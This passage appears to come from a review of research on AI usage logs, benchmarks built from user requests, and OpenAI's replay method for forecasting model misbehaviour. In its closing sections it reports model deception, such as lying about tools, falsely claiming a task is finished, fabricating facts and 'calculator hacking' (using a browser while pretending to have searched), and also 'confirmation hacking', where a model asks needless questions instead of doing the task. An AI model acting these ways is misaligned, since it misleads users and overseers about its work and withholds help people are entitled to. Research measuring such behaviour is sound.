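Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", though it says some of the rise may come from users changing the default setting to suit their preferences. New users may approve every step because they have not found the automatic approval setting. Others may turn it on because clicking is tedious, whether or not they trust the agent.

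The rise could even occur if nobody changed at all. Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent, of whom 200 always approve automatically and 800 never do. The cautious ones find it slow and are more likely to give up. By the 750th session, 150 of the first group and 200 of the second remain:

start: 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

after 750 sessions: 150 ÷ 350 = 43%

These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's result without any growth in trust. It is unknown how much of the real result arose this way, but the users at the far end of the curve are certainly unusual. The analysis includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

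More detailed records could separate the explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| People come to trust the agent | The same person approves automatically more often over time, and less often after a costly mistake | Each person's approvals from the first session onwards, with the agent's mistakes marked |
| New users keep the default | Many people switch once, soon after discovering the setting | The date of every change of setting |
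| Cautious people leave | Those who stay approved automatically from the beginning | Early approval rates of people who later left |
| People bring safer tasks | The same person approves automatically on a hobby project but not on a company's payment system | The stakes of each session |
| The models improve | People who join later approve automatically sooner | Approval rates by sign-up date, at the same number of sessions |

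The most informative of these would probably be the early records of people who left, because Anthropic could compare them with the records of people who stayed, without having to contact anyone. It could also measure the effect of the default with a small randomised trial. Giving automatic approval to beginners at random might damage someone's files, but Anthropic could instead show a random half of new users a note explaining the setting. If many of them then switched to automatic approval, a low rate of use among other beginners would be weak evidence of distrust.

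Chatterji and colleagues made a related comparison for ChatGPT, grouping users by when they signed up. They found that more than two-thirds of the growth in personal use occurred within these groups, so it did not come mainly from newcomers with different interests. But each group also loses members over time, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

Behaviour alone would still not show why someone clicked. A person who approves everything automatically may be reading each line as it appears or not watching at all. Anthropic could ask a sample of users for their reasons when they change the setting, much as Penda's staff had to visit the clinics to learn why clinicians were ignoring warnings.

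### Whether expertise makes coding agents more useful

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed could count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must apply.

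| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% for all other users |

Verified success means the model rated the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The comparison adjusts for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Working in software made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations reached verified success, compared with 29% of those by everyone else.

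Anthropic says that success depends on how well people understand the problem, but its measure of expertise is partly circular because the model rates expertise and success from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a clear request, the user may spend the next hour asking confused questions and look like a novice. A user whose session goes well has little reason to look confused. Some of the gap in success between experts and novices could therefore arise because success makes users look more expert.

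The definition of success may also favour experts, who are more likely to run tests and save finished work in a form the classifier recognises. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any occupation, but Anthropic notes that they may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. Partial success, the looser measure, depends less on such habits and still shows a gap of about 14 percentage points, so these habits probably don't explain the whole gap.

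A better test would rate a person's expertise from earlier sessions, or from the opening request alone, and then compare that rating with how later work turned out. The sample averages only 1.7 sessions per person, so many users have few or no earlier sessions to rate. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use.

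### Terms of service and informed consent

People who wore a sound recorder had agreed to take part in a particular study, whereas chatbot users accept terms of service, usually long before anyone has thought of the study. Tamkin and colleagues rely on Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company analyse anonymised conversations in aggregate. Fontana (2025) objected that OpenAI had analysed ChatGPT conversations without users' explicit consent.

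The companies can argue that researchers learn nothing about individuals. For the ChatGPT study, Harvard reports that nobody on the research team saw the content of a message. In the latest Signals data, OpenAI also adds small random errors to its figures, a technique called differential privacy, and withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer messages. These measures greatly reduce the harm a study could do to users, but they don't let users choose whether to take part.

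OpenAI excludes from its analysis people who have opted out of training. But some people would let a company study their messages and not train on them, or the reverse. The opt-out can also bias the results. A therapist who types notes about clients has more reason to opt out than someone asking about cooking, so confidential work is probably underrepresented even among consumer accounts.

Asking everyone for specific consent would create other problems. Those who agreed might be unusual, like the conscientious volunteers in the sound-recording study, and users who had just read a consent notice might censor what they typed. Records gathered under general terms largely avoid this self-censorship, because people are not thinking about researchers. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that users may find a system like Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less, and the first remedy they propose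 is being open about the tool.

Privacy also makes the results harder to check. The ChatGPT researchers could not read the private conversations, so they tested their classifiers on public ones, which may differ. To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had to let reviewers read 200 conversations, which gave up some of the privacy that Clio is meant to protect.

### The company under study holds the data

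Outsiders cannot repeat any of these studies, because only the company has the conversations. The company also chooses which questions to ask, which customers to include and when to publish. Clio's first results left out all business customers. Tamkin and colleagues admit that AI companies face competitive pressure to keep usage data to themselves, and that publishing Claude's most common uses could harm Anthropic commercially.

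A company can also choose what to emphasise. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) announced that AI was "moving from something people ask to something they put to work". Its main figure was that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside work. This compares two settings at one time, so it does not show a change. The announcement did not mention that the share of messages about work had been falling since 2024.

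OpenAI has commercial reasons to emphasise either work or personal use of ChatGPT. Employees who use it for work may persuade their employers to buy business accounts, while Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) points out that personal use could help OpenAI sell advertising. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) notes that OpenAI shows adverts only on its two cheapest plans, Free and Go, where personal use is most common. About three-quarters of messages on the Free plan were unrelated to work.

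Still, anyone can download the spreadsheets that show the falling share of work use, along with OpenAI's classification instructions. OpenAI (2026) also promises quarterly updates, which make it harder for the company to skip a quarter with awkward results. Readers can check the company's headline against its totals, but without the conversations they cannot check the totals themselves.

Companies could let outsiders check more without sharing private messages. An independent researcher could write the questions and classification instructions in advance, and the company could run them on its stored conversations and agree to publish the totals whatever they were. Anthropic could find out this way whether the people who stopped using Claude Code were the ones who had been approving every step.

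## Benchmarks built from recorded user requests

Usage records can also supply the questions for a benchmark, so that its tasks come from people who wanted something done. However, recorded requests rarely come with correct answers, and many are too easy to reveal differences between good models. Solving either problem usually changes the original sample of requests.

### What people ask and what benchmarks test

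*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) compared the usual benchmarks with ordinary use. It drew on a survey of over 18,000 Danish workers and more than four million Claude prompts, which Anthropic had matched to a US government list of job tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for over half of the prompts. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* lists the six capabilities these tasks required and the benchmark that came closest to testing each.

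| Capability | Example | Closest benchmark in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Finding out why code won't run | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | Checking a report for tone and clarity | None |
| Generation | Writing a product description | Chatbot Arena's creative writing category |
| Summarisation | Reducing an article to three points | Facts Grounding |
| Information retrieval | Finding out who wrote *Macbeth* | SimpleQA |
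| Data structuring | Converting references to another style | None |

People wanted technical assistance in 65.1% of tasks and their work reviewed in 58.9%, and one task could call for several capabilities. None of the benchmarks that AI companies were reporting tested reviewing work.

The exact percentages apply to Claude, whose users do more programming than ChatGPT's, so technical assistance would probably rank lower for ChatGPT. But there is no test for reviewing work, regardless of whose users the researchers count.

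### Free access in exchange for conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies need a public collection of real requests to build a benchmark from them. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected one by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, both OpenAI models now long out of date. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept and then confirm an agreement about the collection and sharing of their data before they could type anything. The researchers gathered just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024.

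This is much clearer consent than accepting a company's terms of service. The offer also shaped who took part, because it appealed to people who knew about Hugging Face, wanted a good model without paying, and didn't mind strangers reading what they wrote. People with confidential material, such as a lawyer working on a contract, had a strong reason not to take part.

About 30% of the addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% of opening requests were for creative writing or help with writing, and 6.7% were for coding. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, writing made up about 28% of messages. Differences in how the two studies sorted requests are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

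A few enthusiasts can also account for a noticeable part of the collection. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent one prompt for getting around the chatbot's rules 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, showed a distinct cluster of requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of a million conversations, it showed a cluster about chemistry instead.

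At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and most of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual. Being recorded evidently did not inhibit everyone. But we cannot tell from the logs how many other people censored themselves, or how many used the service because it was anonymous.

A later release has 4.8 million conversations but is no more reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses. It attributed much of this traffic to something other than people chatting, and used only conversations from before September 2024. Researchers still use the original million conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew its sample of 100,000 from them, and other researchers have used WildChat to predict how newer models will fail.

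### From a log to a benchmark

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) turned WildChat into a benchmark of 1,024 tasks. Lin and colleagues first removed very short or very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, anything not in English, and toxic conversations. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no heavy user could dominate the benchmark.

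Three models then rated the difficulty of each remaining task from "very easy" to "very hard", and the researchers dropped any task that all three rated easy or very easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest, matching the original mix of topics, and human reviewers removed any that made no sense. WildChat's team withheld the conversations set aside for WildBench from the public release to stop models from training on them.

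Since the requests had no correct answers, two models wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. For one user who wanted a poetic essay on the G20 summit, the questions included whether the essay had more than 1,200 words and whether it referred to ancient Indian history. GPT-4-Turbo used the checklist to score each answer from 1 to 10, or to compare it with answers from three other models. Model graders tend to rate long answers higher, so Lin and colleagues could count a narrow win as a tie if the winning answer was much longer.

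Arena-Hard took its 500 tasks mainly from Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the software that selected the tasks based on seven qualities of a good test prompt. The scores agreed with Chatbot Arena's rankings 98.6% of the time, and testing a model cost $20. But coding and debugging made up over 57% of the tasks, according to Lin and colleagues, whereas coding was less than 7% of the sampled requests in WildChat.

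### How selecting hard requests changes the answer

WildBench avoided Arena-Hard's excess of coding by matching the mix of topics in the original user requests. It still left out the easy requests, and leaving them out can change which model scores higher.

Suppose a meal-planning chatbot receives 1,000 requests. Of these, 800 are easy, such as finding a substitute for crème fraîche, and 200 are hard, such as planning a week of dinners for a vegetarian, a coeliac and a toddler who won't eat green food.

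| | Easy requests answered well | Hard requests answered well | All requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 50% | 88.4% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 84.0% |

The researcher used a log to learn how well the models serve these users. A benchmark made only from the hard requests would discard 80% of the requests and put model B ahead by ten points, even though model A would answer 44 more of the 1,000 requests well. Matching the mix of topics would not help, because every request here is about meals.

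She could keep some easy requests and weight the results by how common each kind is:

model A: (0.8 × 98%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 88.4%

A benchmark that includes easy requests needs more requests to show a difference between models, because nearly every good model gets the easy ones right. There are also good reasons to care about hard requests in particular. For example, a wrong answer about coeliac disease matters more than a poor substitute for crème fraîche. If researchers select for hard requests, they should report the score as performance on hard requests.

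Lin and colleagues defend their selection by noting that WildBench's comparisons correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ratings of the top models on hard tasks. But a correlation on hard tasks can't show whether WildBench would rank models correctly on everything people ask.

Another problem is who decides what a good answer contains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, object that WildBench's checklists contain a model's guesses about what the user wanted, and that over 70% of its tasks have a single turn. They built the benchmark ExpectBench from WildChat users' follow-up messages. If a user asks for a recipe and then writes that she has no oven, the benchmark gives the model being tested the original request and checks whether its recipe avoids the oven.

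The best of six models, GPT-4o, scored 2.72 out of 5. This score makes the models look worse than they are, because each criterion is something that an earlier chatbot's answer had failed to provide, and users who were satisfied straight away contributed no criteria. Some criteria, like the missing oven, may also be impossible to guess from the request. All six models are now old, and most were small even at the time, so the score gives little indication of how current models would do.

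### Three benchmarks for agents

An agent is harder to test than a chatbot because its work depends on the user's files and software. Three teams have built agent benchmarks from usage records. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt people's tasks so that programs could score them. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) kept scientists' requests unchanged and used models to grade the results. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used new tasks that developers wrote based on groups of similar requests.

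| | RealClawBench | K-Bench | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 110,170 agent sessions by one organisation's employees | About 18,000 sessions on a science platform | 10.5 million requests to personal assistants |
| Tasks | 281 | 178 | 100 |
| What the agent receives | A rewritten request and reconstructed files | The user's first message and attachments, unchanged | A request and files written by developers |
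| Scoring | Programs | Three model graders | A model grader for 90 tasks, programs for 10 |
| Best result | 65.8% of tasks | 8.04 out of 10 | 62.5% of attempts |

**RealClawBench** is built from recorded sessions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Of the 110,170 sessions, 76,155 involved these tools. Lv and colleagues removed noise and repeated attempts, which left 40,713, and then kept the 6,995 high-quality sessions. A scoring program was feasible for 5,260 of these. After sampling and review, 281 remained, or about one in 270 of the sessions with tools.

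For each task they reconstructed the files the agent would need and rewrote the request so that it made sense alone, which for a message like "now do the same for the other one" would mean naming the file and the operation. A program then checks the result, for example whether a file exists and has the right contents. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 14 models, passed 65.8% of the tasks on average, and 75.1% at least once in three attempts. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

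Lv and colleagues checked whether the filtering had distorted the sample. They used a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The final tasks differed from the 76,155 sessions by less than 0.05 in the type of task and the number of user turns, available tools and tool calls.

These four comparisons can miss a large change within a category. Suppose half of the requests to create a file are for spreadsheets and half are for posters. No program can judge whether a poster looks good, so the researchers remove the posters. If they replace them with more spreadsheets, file creation keeps its share and the measure stays at 0. Lv and colleagues removed tasks that required subjective or aesthetic judgement, and they acknowledge that tasks involving private services or credentials were also more likely to drop out.

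The RealClawBench paper also reports that its requests name files, limits and commands far more often than those in other benchmarks. For example, 91.8% of its requests state an explicit constraint. But these figures describe the rewritten instructions, so some of the detail may come from the researchers rather than the employees.

To build K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions at random from K-Dense Web, their company's AI platform for scientists, and gave nine models the first message and any attached files from each. They dropped 22 sessions that at least one model had refused or failed to complete, so the benchmark doesn't cover requests near the limits of what companies allow.

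Three model graders opened the files each agent produced and scored the work from 0 to 10. A score of 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept it with minor edits. Scores averaged 7.33 for communication and 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and all nine models scored lower on accuracy than on communication. Almost half of the runs produced no output file, although a written answer was sometimes enough. A grader that read only the agent's final message could easily have missed both problems.

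The graders largely agreed on how to rank the nine models, but not on how good the work was. Two of the graders were also among the nine models, which mattered for the highest ranks.

| Grader | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Average of all three | 8.04 | 7.62 |
| Average without GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.11 | 8.22 |

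GPT-5.6 Sol came first only when the scores it gave as a grader were included. Brueckner and colleagues hid the models' names, but a model may still recognise its own style, or its grading may favour the same qualities its own work tends to have. They treat first place as unresolved. No human scored any of the work, so nobody knows whether scientists would agree with the graders about which work deserves an 8.

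K-Bench keeps the scientist's first message unchanged but discards everything after it, so the exchange is only partly realistic. A scientist who sends a vague request can answer a question about it, but in K-Bench an agent that sensibly asks which of two datasets to use gets no reply.

Users also lose some privacy when their requests are used unchanged. K-Dense's terms of service allowed the analysis, but users had not individually agreed to it, and the researchers sent users' messages and attachments to outside model providers without removing private details. The providers had agreed not to keep the data. Because the tasks are confidential, outsiders can recalculate the published averages but cannot test a new model on the tasks.

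**ShellBench.** Koc and colleagues started with 10.5 million requests from users who had agreed to share them for research. This was the largest set of records among the benchmarks in this section, but ShellBench kept the least of each record. Software grouped the requests by meaning, and a model read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups. The model classified 233 of these groups as coherent and wrote a short scenario for each. Developers then used the scenarios to invent tasks with emails, receipts, calendars and outdated documents. A typical task has 188 files. Two senior reviewers had to approve each finished task.

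The developers know the right answer because they planted it. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for a group of friends. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email mentions a private event there that evening. Of 531 attempts, 522 (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 152 (29%) passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the files behind the decision, which the request had asked for. The pass rate therefore understates how often the agent would have satisfied someone who only wanted a recommendation.

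ShellBench requires an agent to meet every criterion, and a typical task has seven or eight. Even an agent that met each one 94% of the time would often fail:

0.94⁸ = 0.61, or 61% of tasks passed

This assumes that failures are independent, but it shows how much the headline figure of 62.5% depends on the number of criteria. In 77 of the 90 tasks scored by a model grader, at least one criterion required the agent to name its sources. It seems unlikely that so many people ask for sources when they want help with a bill or a trip.

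The grader was also less reliable when it failed an answer than when it passed one. Human annotators agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Its kappa with the annotators was 0.75, close to that of coders of sound recordings. But when the researchers graded 40 unchanged submissions several times, six received both a pass and a fail.

Koc told Rubio-Licht that the team wanted tasks that "gave us good signals on how the models were performing" (*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, 2026). This is a reasonable aim for a benchmark, but a task can distinguish models well without being common. ShellBench gives its 100 tasks equal weight, regardless of how many people made each kind of request.

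### Realism against checkable answers

The three benchmarks show a trade-off between realism and scoring. K-Bench preserves what people wrote but has no answers to check against, so its scores depend on the graders. RealClawBench has scores that anyone can reproduce, but only for requests whose results a program can check. ShellBench can include messy situations and still have known answers because its developers made them up.

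No one has measured how much each choice affects the results, since the teams started from different records and tested different models. A single team could do so by taking 500 requests from one log, writing scoring programs wherever possible, having experts grade all the work, and comparing the two sets of scores. If models did much worse on the requests without a scoring program, RealClawBench's method would overstate their performance.

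Researchers could also ask the people who made the requests. A scientist who sent K-Dense a dataset in July knows what she wanted from it and could say in August whether an answer was useful. This would take users' time, and those who agreed might be unusual, but even 50 of them would provide some check on what the graders count as an 8.

### Questions people ask with their hands full

Typed records leave out much of what people say when they need help with something in front of them. For *Is This It?*, Bohus, Andrist and colleagues (2024) recorded nine people using Sigma, an AI assistant that runs on a headset and gives spoken instructions. Each person did two to four tasks in a laboratory, such as changing a computer's hard drive or making coffee with an unfamiliar machine. The use was staged, but participants came up with their own questions as they needed them.

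The researchers sorted 284 of the participants' remarks and found that 38% were requests for help, 42% were self-talk, 13% concerned moving between steps, and 7% acknowledged something the assistant had said. An assistant would therefore have to work out whether to answer each remark. Participants said just "OK" 33 times, and a transcript alone would not show that 12 of these meant a step was finished, 11 were self-talk and 10 were acknowledgements.

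The requests also differed from those in OpenEQA, a benchmark of questions from people who watched videos of homes and imagined what they would ask an assistant. The word "it" appeared in 21% of the remarks to Sigma but 3% of OpenEQA's questions. Someone watching a video might ask what is to the left of the bed, while a participant held up a part and asked, "Is this it?" To answer, the assistant would need to remember which part it had just mentioned and see what he was holding.

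Some of this difference must come from the activities, because people talk differently about assembling a machine than about the contents of a bedroom. The 21% also seems to include remarks that were not questions. Bohus and colleagues could separate these effects by showing the Sigma recordings without sound to other people and having them write the questions they would have asked. Both sets of questions would then be about the same coffee machine, so any remaining difference would come from writing questions afterwards.

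### Whether testing a model shows how a product will behave

Even a perfect sample of requests might not be enough. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of a model cannot establish how a product built on it will behave. They write the behaviour as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

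M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting, including its users and whoever supervises them. For example, two hospitals might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, but a test of the model alone gives both the same score.

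Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders rate 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction (kappa = 0.87). None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helped the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. WildBench received 1 out of 2 for keeping track of earlier turns, 1 for realistic work, and 0 for the other six aspects. Its requests come from real conversations, but it scores a single reply. The researchers conclude that a benchmark's design determines what it measures, and that using real data does not by itself make it a test of interaction.

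They also tested three models with four sets of instructions, in 180 transcripts. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 to help users verify its answers raised its score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33 with the same instructions. Testing the models only with plain instructions would not have shown which one would change.

If behaviour depends on three things, measuring one of them cannot determine it exactly. The same is true of almost any test, and many tests still predict fairly well. How serious this limit is depends on how much the software and the setting change the result.

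ShellBench provides some evidence about how much results depend on the harness, the program through which a model reads files and takes actions. Koc and colleagues ran eleven models in each of five harnesses. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates, and the choice of harness for 0.4%. Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one could therefore safely ignore the harness.

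But the eleven models included some very weak ones, which raises the model's share. Among the five best, the model accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%. The remaining 17.9% came from particular combinations of the two and from chance. In a harness called Pi, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.0%, but in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0%. Testing each model in only one harness could therefore have put either ahead.

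This is only a partial test of the argument. All five harnesses are general-purpose agents, which probably differ from one another less than the two hospitals' systems do. The setting did not vary, since no users took part. The surrounding software may also affect pass rates less than it affects habits like asking questions or admitting doubt, which are the main concern of Vishwarupe and colleagues.

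The audit shows what benchmarks leave out but, like most research on benchmarks, does not compare benchmark scores with what happens to users. A benchmark could score 0 on all eight aspects and still rank products as users would.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, but may not show whether users can tell a right answer from a wrong one. This is their reply to the objection that companies already measure their products directly with such figures. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval in Claude Code support their argument to some extent, because those figures can't show whether anyone was watching.

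ShellBench came out six months after the audit and partly fills the largest gap the audit found. It requires agents to name their sources, and 331 otherwise acceptable restaurant recommendations failed this requirement. Named sources would also let a user check that a recommendation did not rely on the outdated listing. Koc and colleagues could report two pass rates, one for choosing the right restaurant and one for giving the user enough information to verify the choice. Usage records could then show how often people open the files an agent names.

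## Replaying real conversations to predict how a new model will behave

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. An unreleased model continues a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, and graders count how often its replies break the rules or mislead the user. After release, researchers can compare the forecast with the model's behaviour in real conversations. Benchmarks like WildBench and ShellBench can't provide such a forecast because they compare models on a limited set of selected tasks.

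### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps.

1. Researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each message and everything before it, and delete the reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes its own reply, using software that resembles the real product.
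3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a model grader for each one. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders read the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a woman asked ChatGPT to plan a week of dinners, received a plan, and then wrote that her daughter has coeliac disease. In the replay, the new model receives her request, the old model's plan and the message about her daughter, and writes a reply to that message, which the woman never sees.

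The comparison uses two quantities:

forecast rate = replayed replies that the grader flags ÷ all replayed replies

multiplicative error = forecast ÷ observed rate, or observed rate ÷ forecast, whichever is larger

The error of a forecast is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. If graders flag 10 of every 100,000 real replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 per 100,000 both have an error of 1.5, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. Ratios suit rare behaviour because being wrong by 10 per 100,000 matters much more when the true rate is 2 than when it is 300. A count of zero could make the ratio infinite, so the researchers add half a case to every count, which turns zero flags in 200,000 replies into a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

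Replay comes close to Brunswik's idea of sampling situations because it keeps easy and dull requests in roughly the proportions people make them. WildBench, by contrast, removed the easy ones.

### How well it predicted four releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

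They compared the method with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They used each method to predict whether each of nine types of disallowed content would become more or less common with each new model.

| Change in the real rate | Replay predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
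| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The 92% applies only to large changes, and nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. Someone deciding whether to release a model can therefore expect a score closer to 74%. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses on large changes concerned extremism. The difficult prompts on that topic had produced no failures in any of the models, so they could not be used to predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay got 9 of 10 large changes right and the difficult prompts got 7 of 10.

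Replay can also forecast rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecast and observed rates were correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because certain kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

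A harder test is whether replay predicts better than assuming that nothing will change. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would do better. The data did not support this. If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66). Replay predicted better in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9.

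A few categories show why the overall result was so even.

| Flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
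| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before a release. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results nearly cancelled out under the researchers' scoring rule. Assuming no change still scored better than replay, mostly because of calculator hacking.

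Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. In April, after the release but before they had seen the model's real rates, they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts. They report that they later found two errors in their figures for the comparison methods, and that correcting them made replay look worse. The final comparison with the difficult prompts favours replay (p = 0.047), but they do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before the release did not support the claim that replay beats either the difficult prompts (p = 0.13) or assuming no change (p = 0.64).

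The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one retrospective success. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. OpenAI would therefore have learned of the problem before release if it had run the audit then. But calculator hacking was relatively common in GPT-5.1, so this is weak evidence that the audit would find subtler misbehaviour.

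### The largest error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2:

35.2 ÷ 1.7 = 20.7

OpenAI forecast 17 cases per million replies, but the actual rate was 352. GPT-5.2's rate was 110 per million, so the forecast implied a large fall when the rate was about to triple.

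An error like this can have two causes. People may have brought different conversations to the new model, or the replay software may have made the model behave differently from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. The ratio of forecast to observed rate then splits into two parts:

forecast ÷ observed = (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ GPT-5.4 on its own conversations) × (GPT-5.4 on its own conversations ÷ GPT-5.4's real replies)

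The first part reflects only the change in conversations, because both replays use the same model and software. The second reflects only the replay environment, because the conversations are the same. For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations never caused an error larger than a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 of the calculator hacking error (20.7 ÷ 2.5).

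This is fairly encouraging for the method because engineers can fix software but can't control what people ask. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault came from running the replays on a different system from the one that serves users, which they say they have since corrected. They may also be able to reduce the error caused by changes in what people ask by replaying only the latest conversations. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks.

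The two parts can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the change in conversations doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck, and a developer who checked only the forecast would trust a faulty replay.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. By July, having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations gave a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). These figures measure only error from the replay environment, not error in a forecast.

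OpenAI had changed the software so much by then that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. This matters because the comparison after release is the strongest reason to trust the method. OpenAI could avoid this problem by running the old version of the software alongside the new one for one more release.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, OpenAI compared the replay with one from GPT-5.5 instead of with real rates. If the software halves the rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5, a rise from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. The comparison fails if the software affects the two models differently, as it might if only one of them tends to misuse a browser.

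### Why a real conversation looks less like a test

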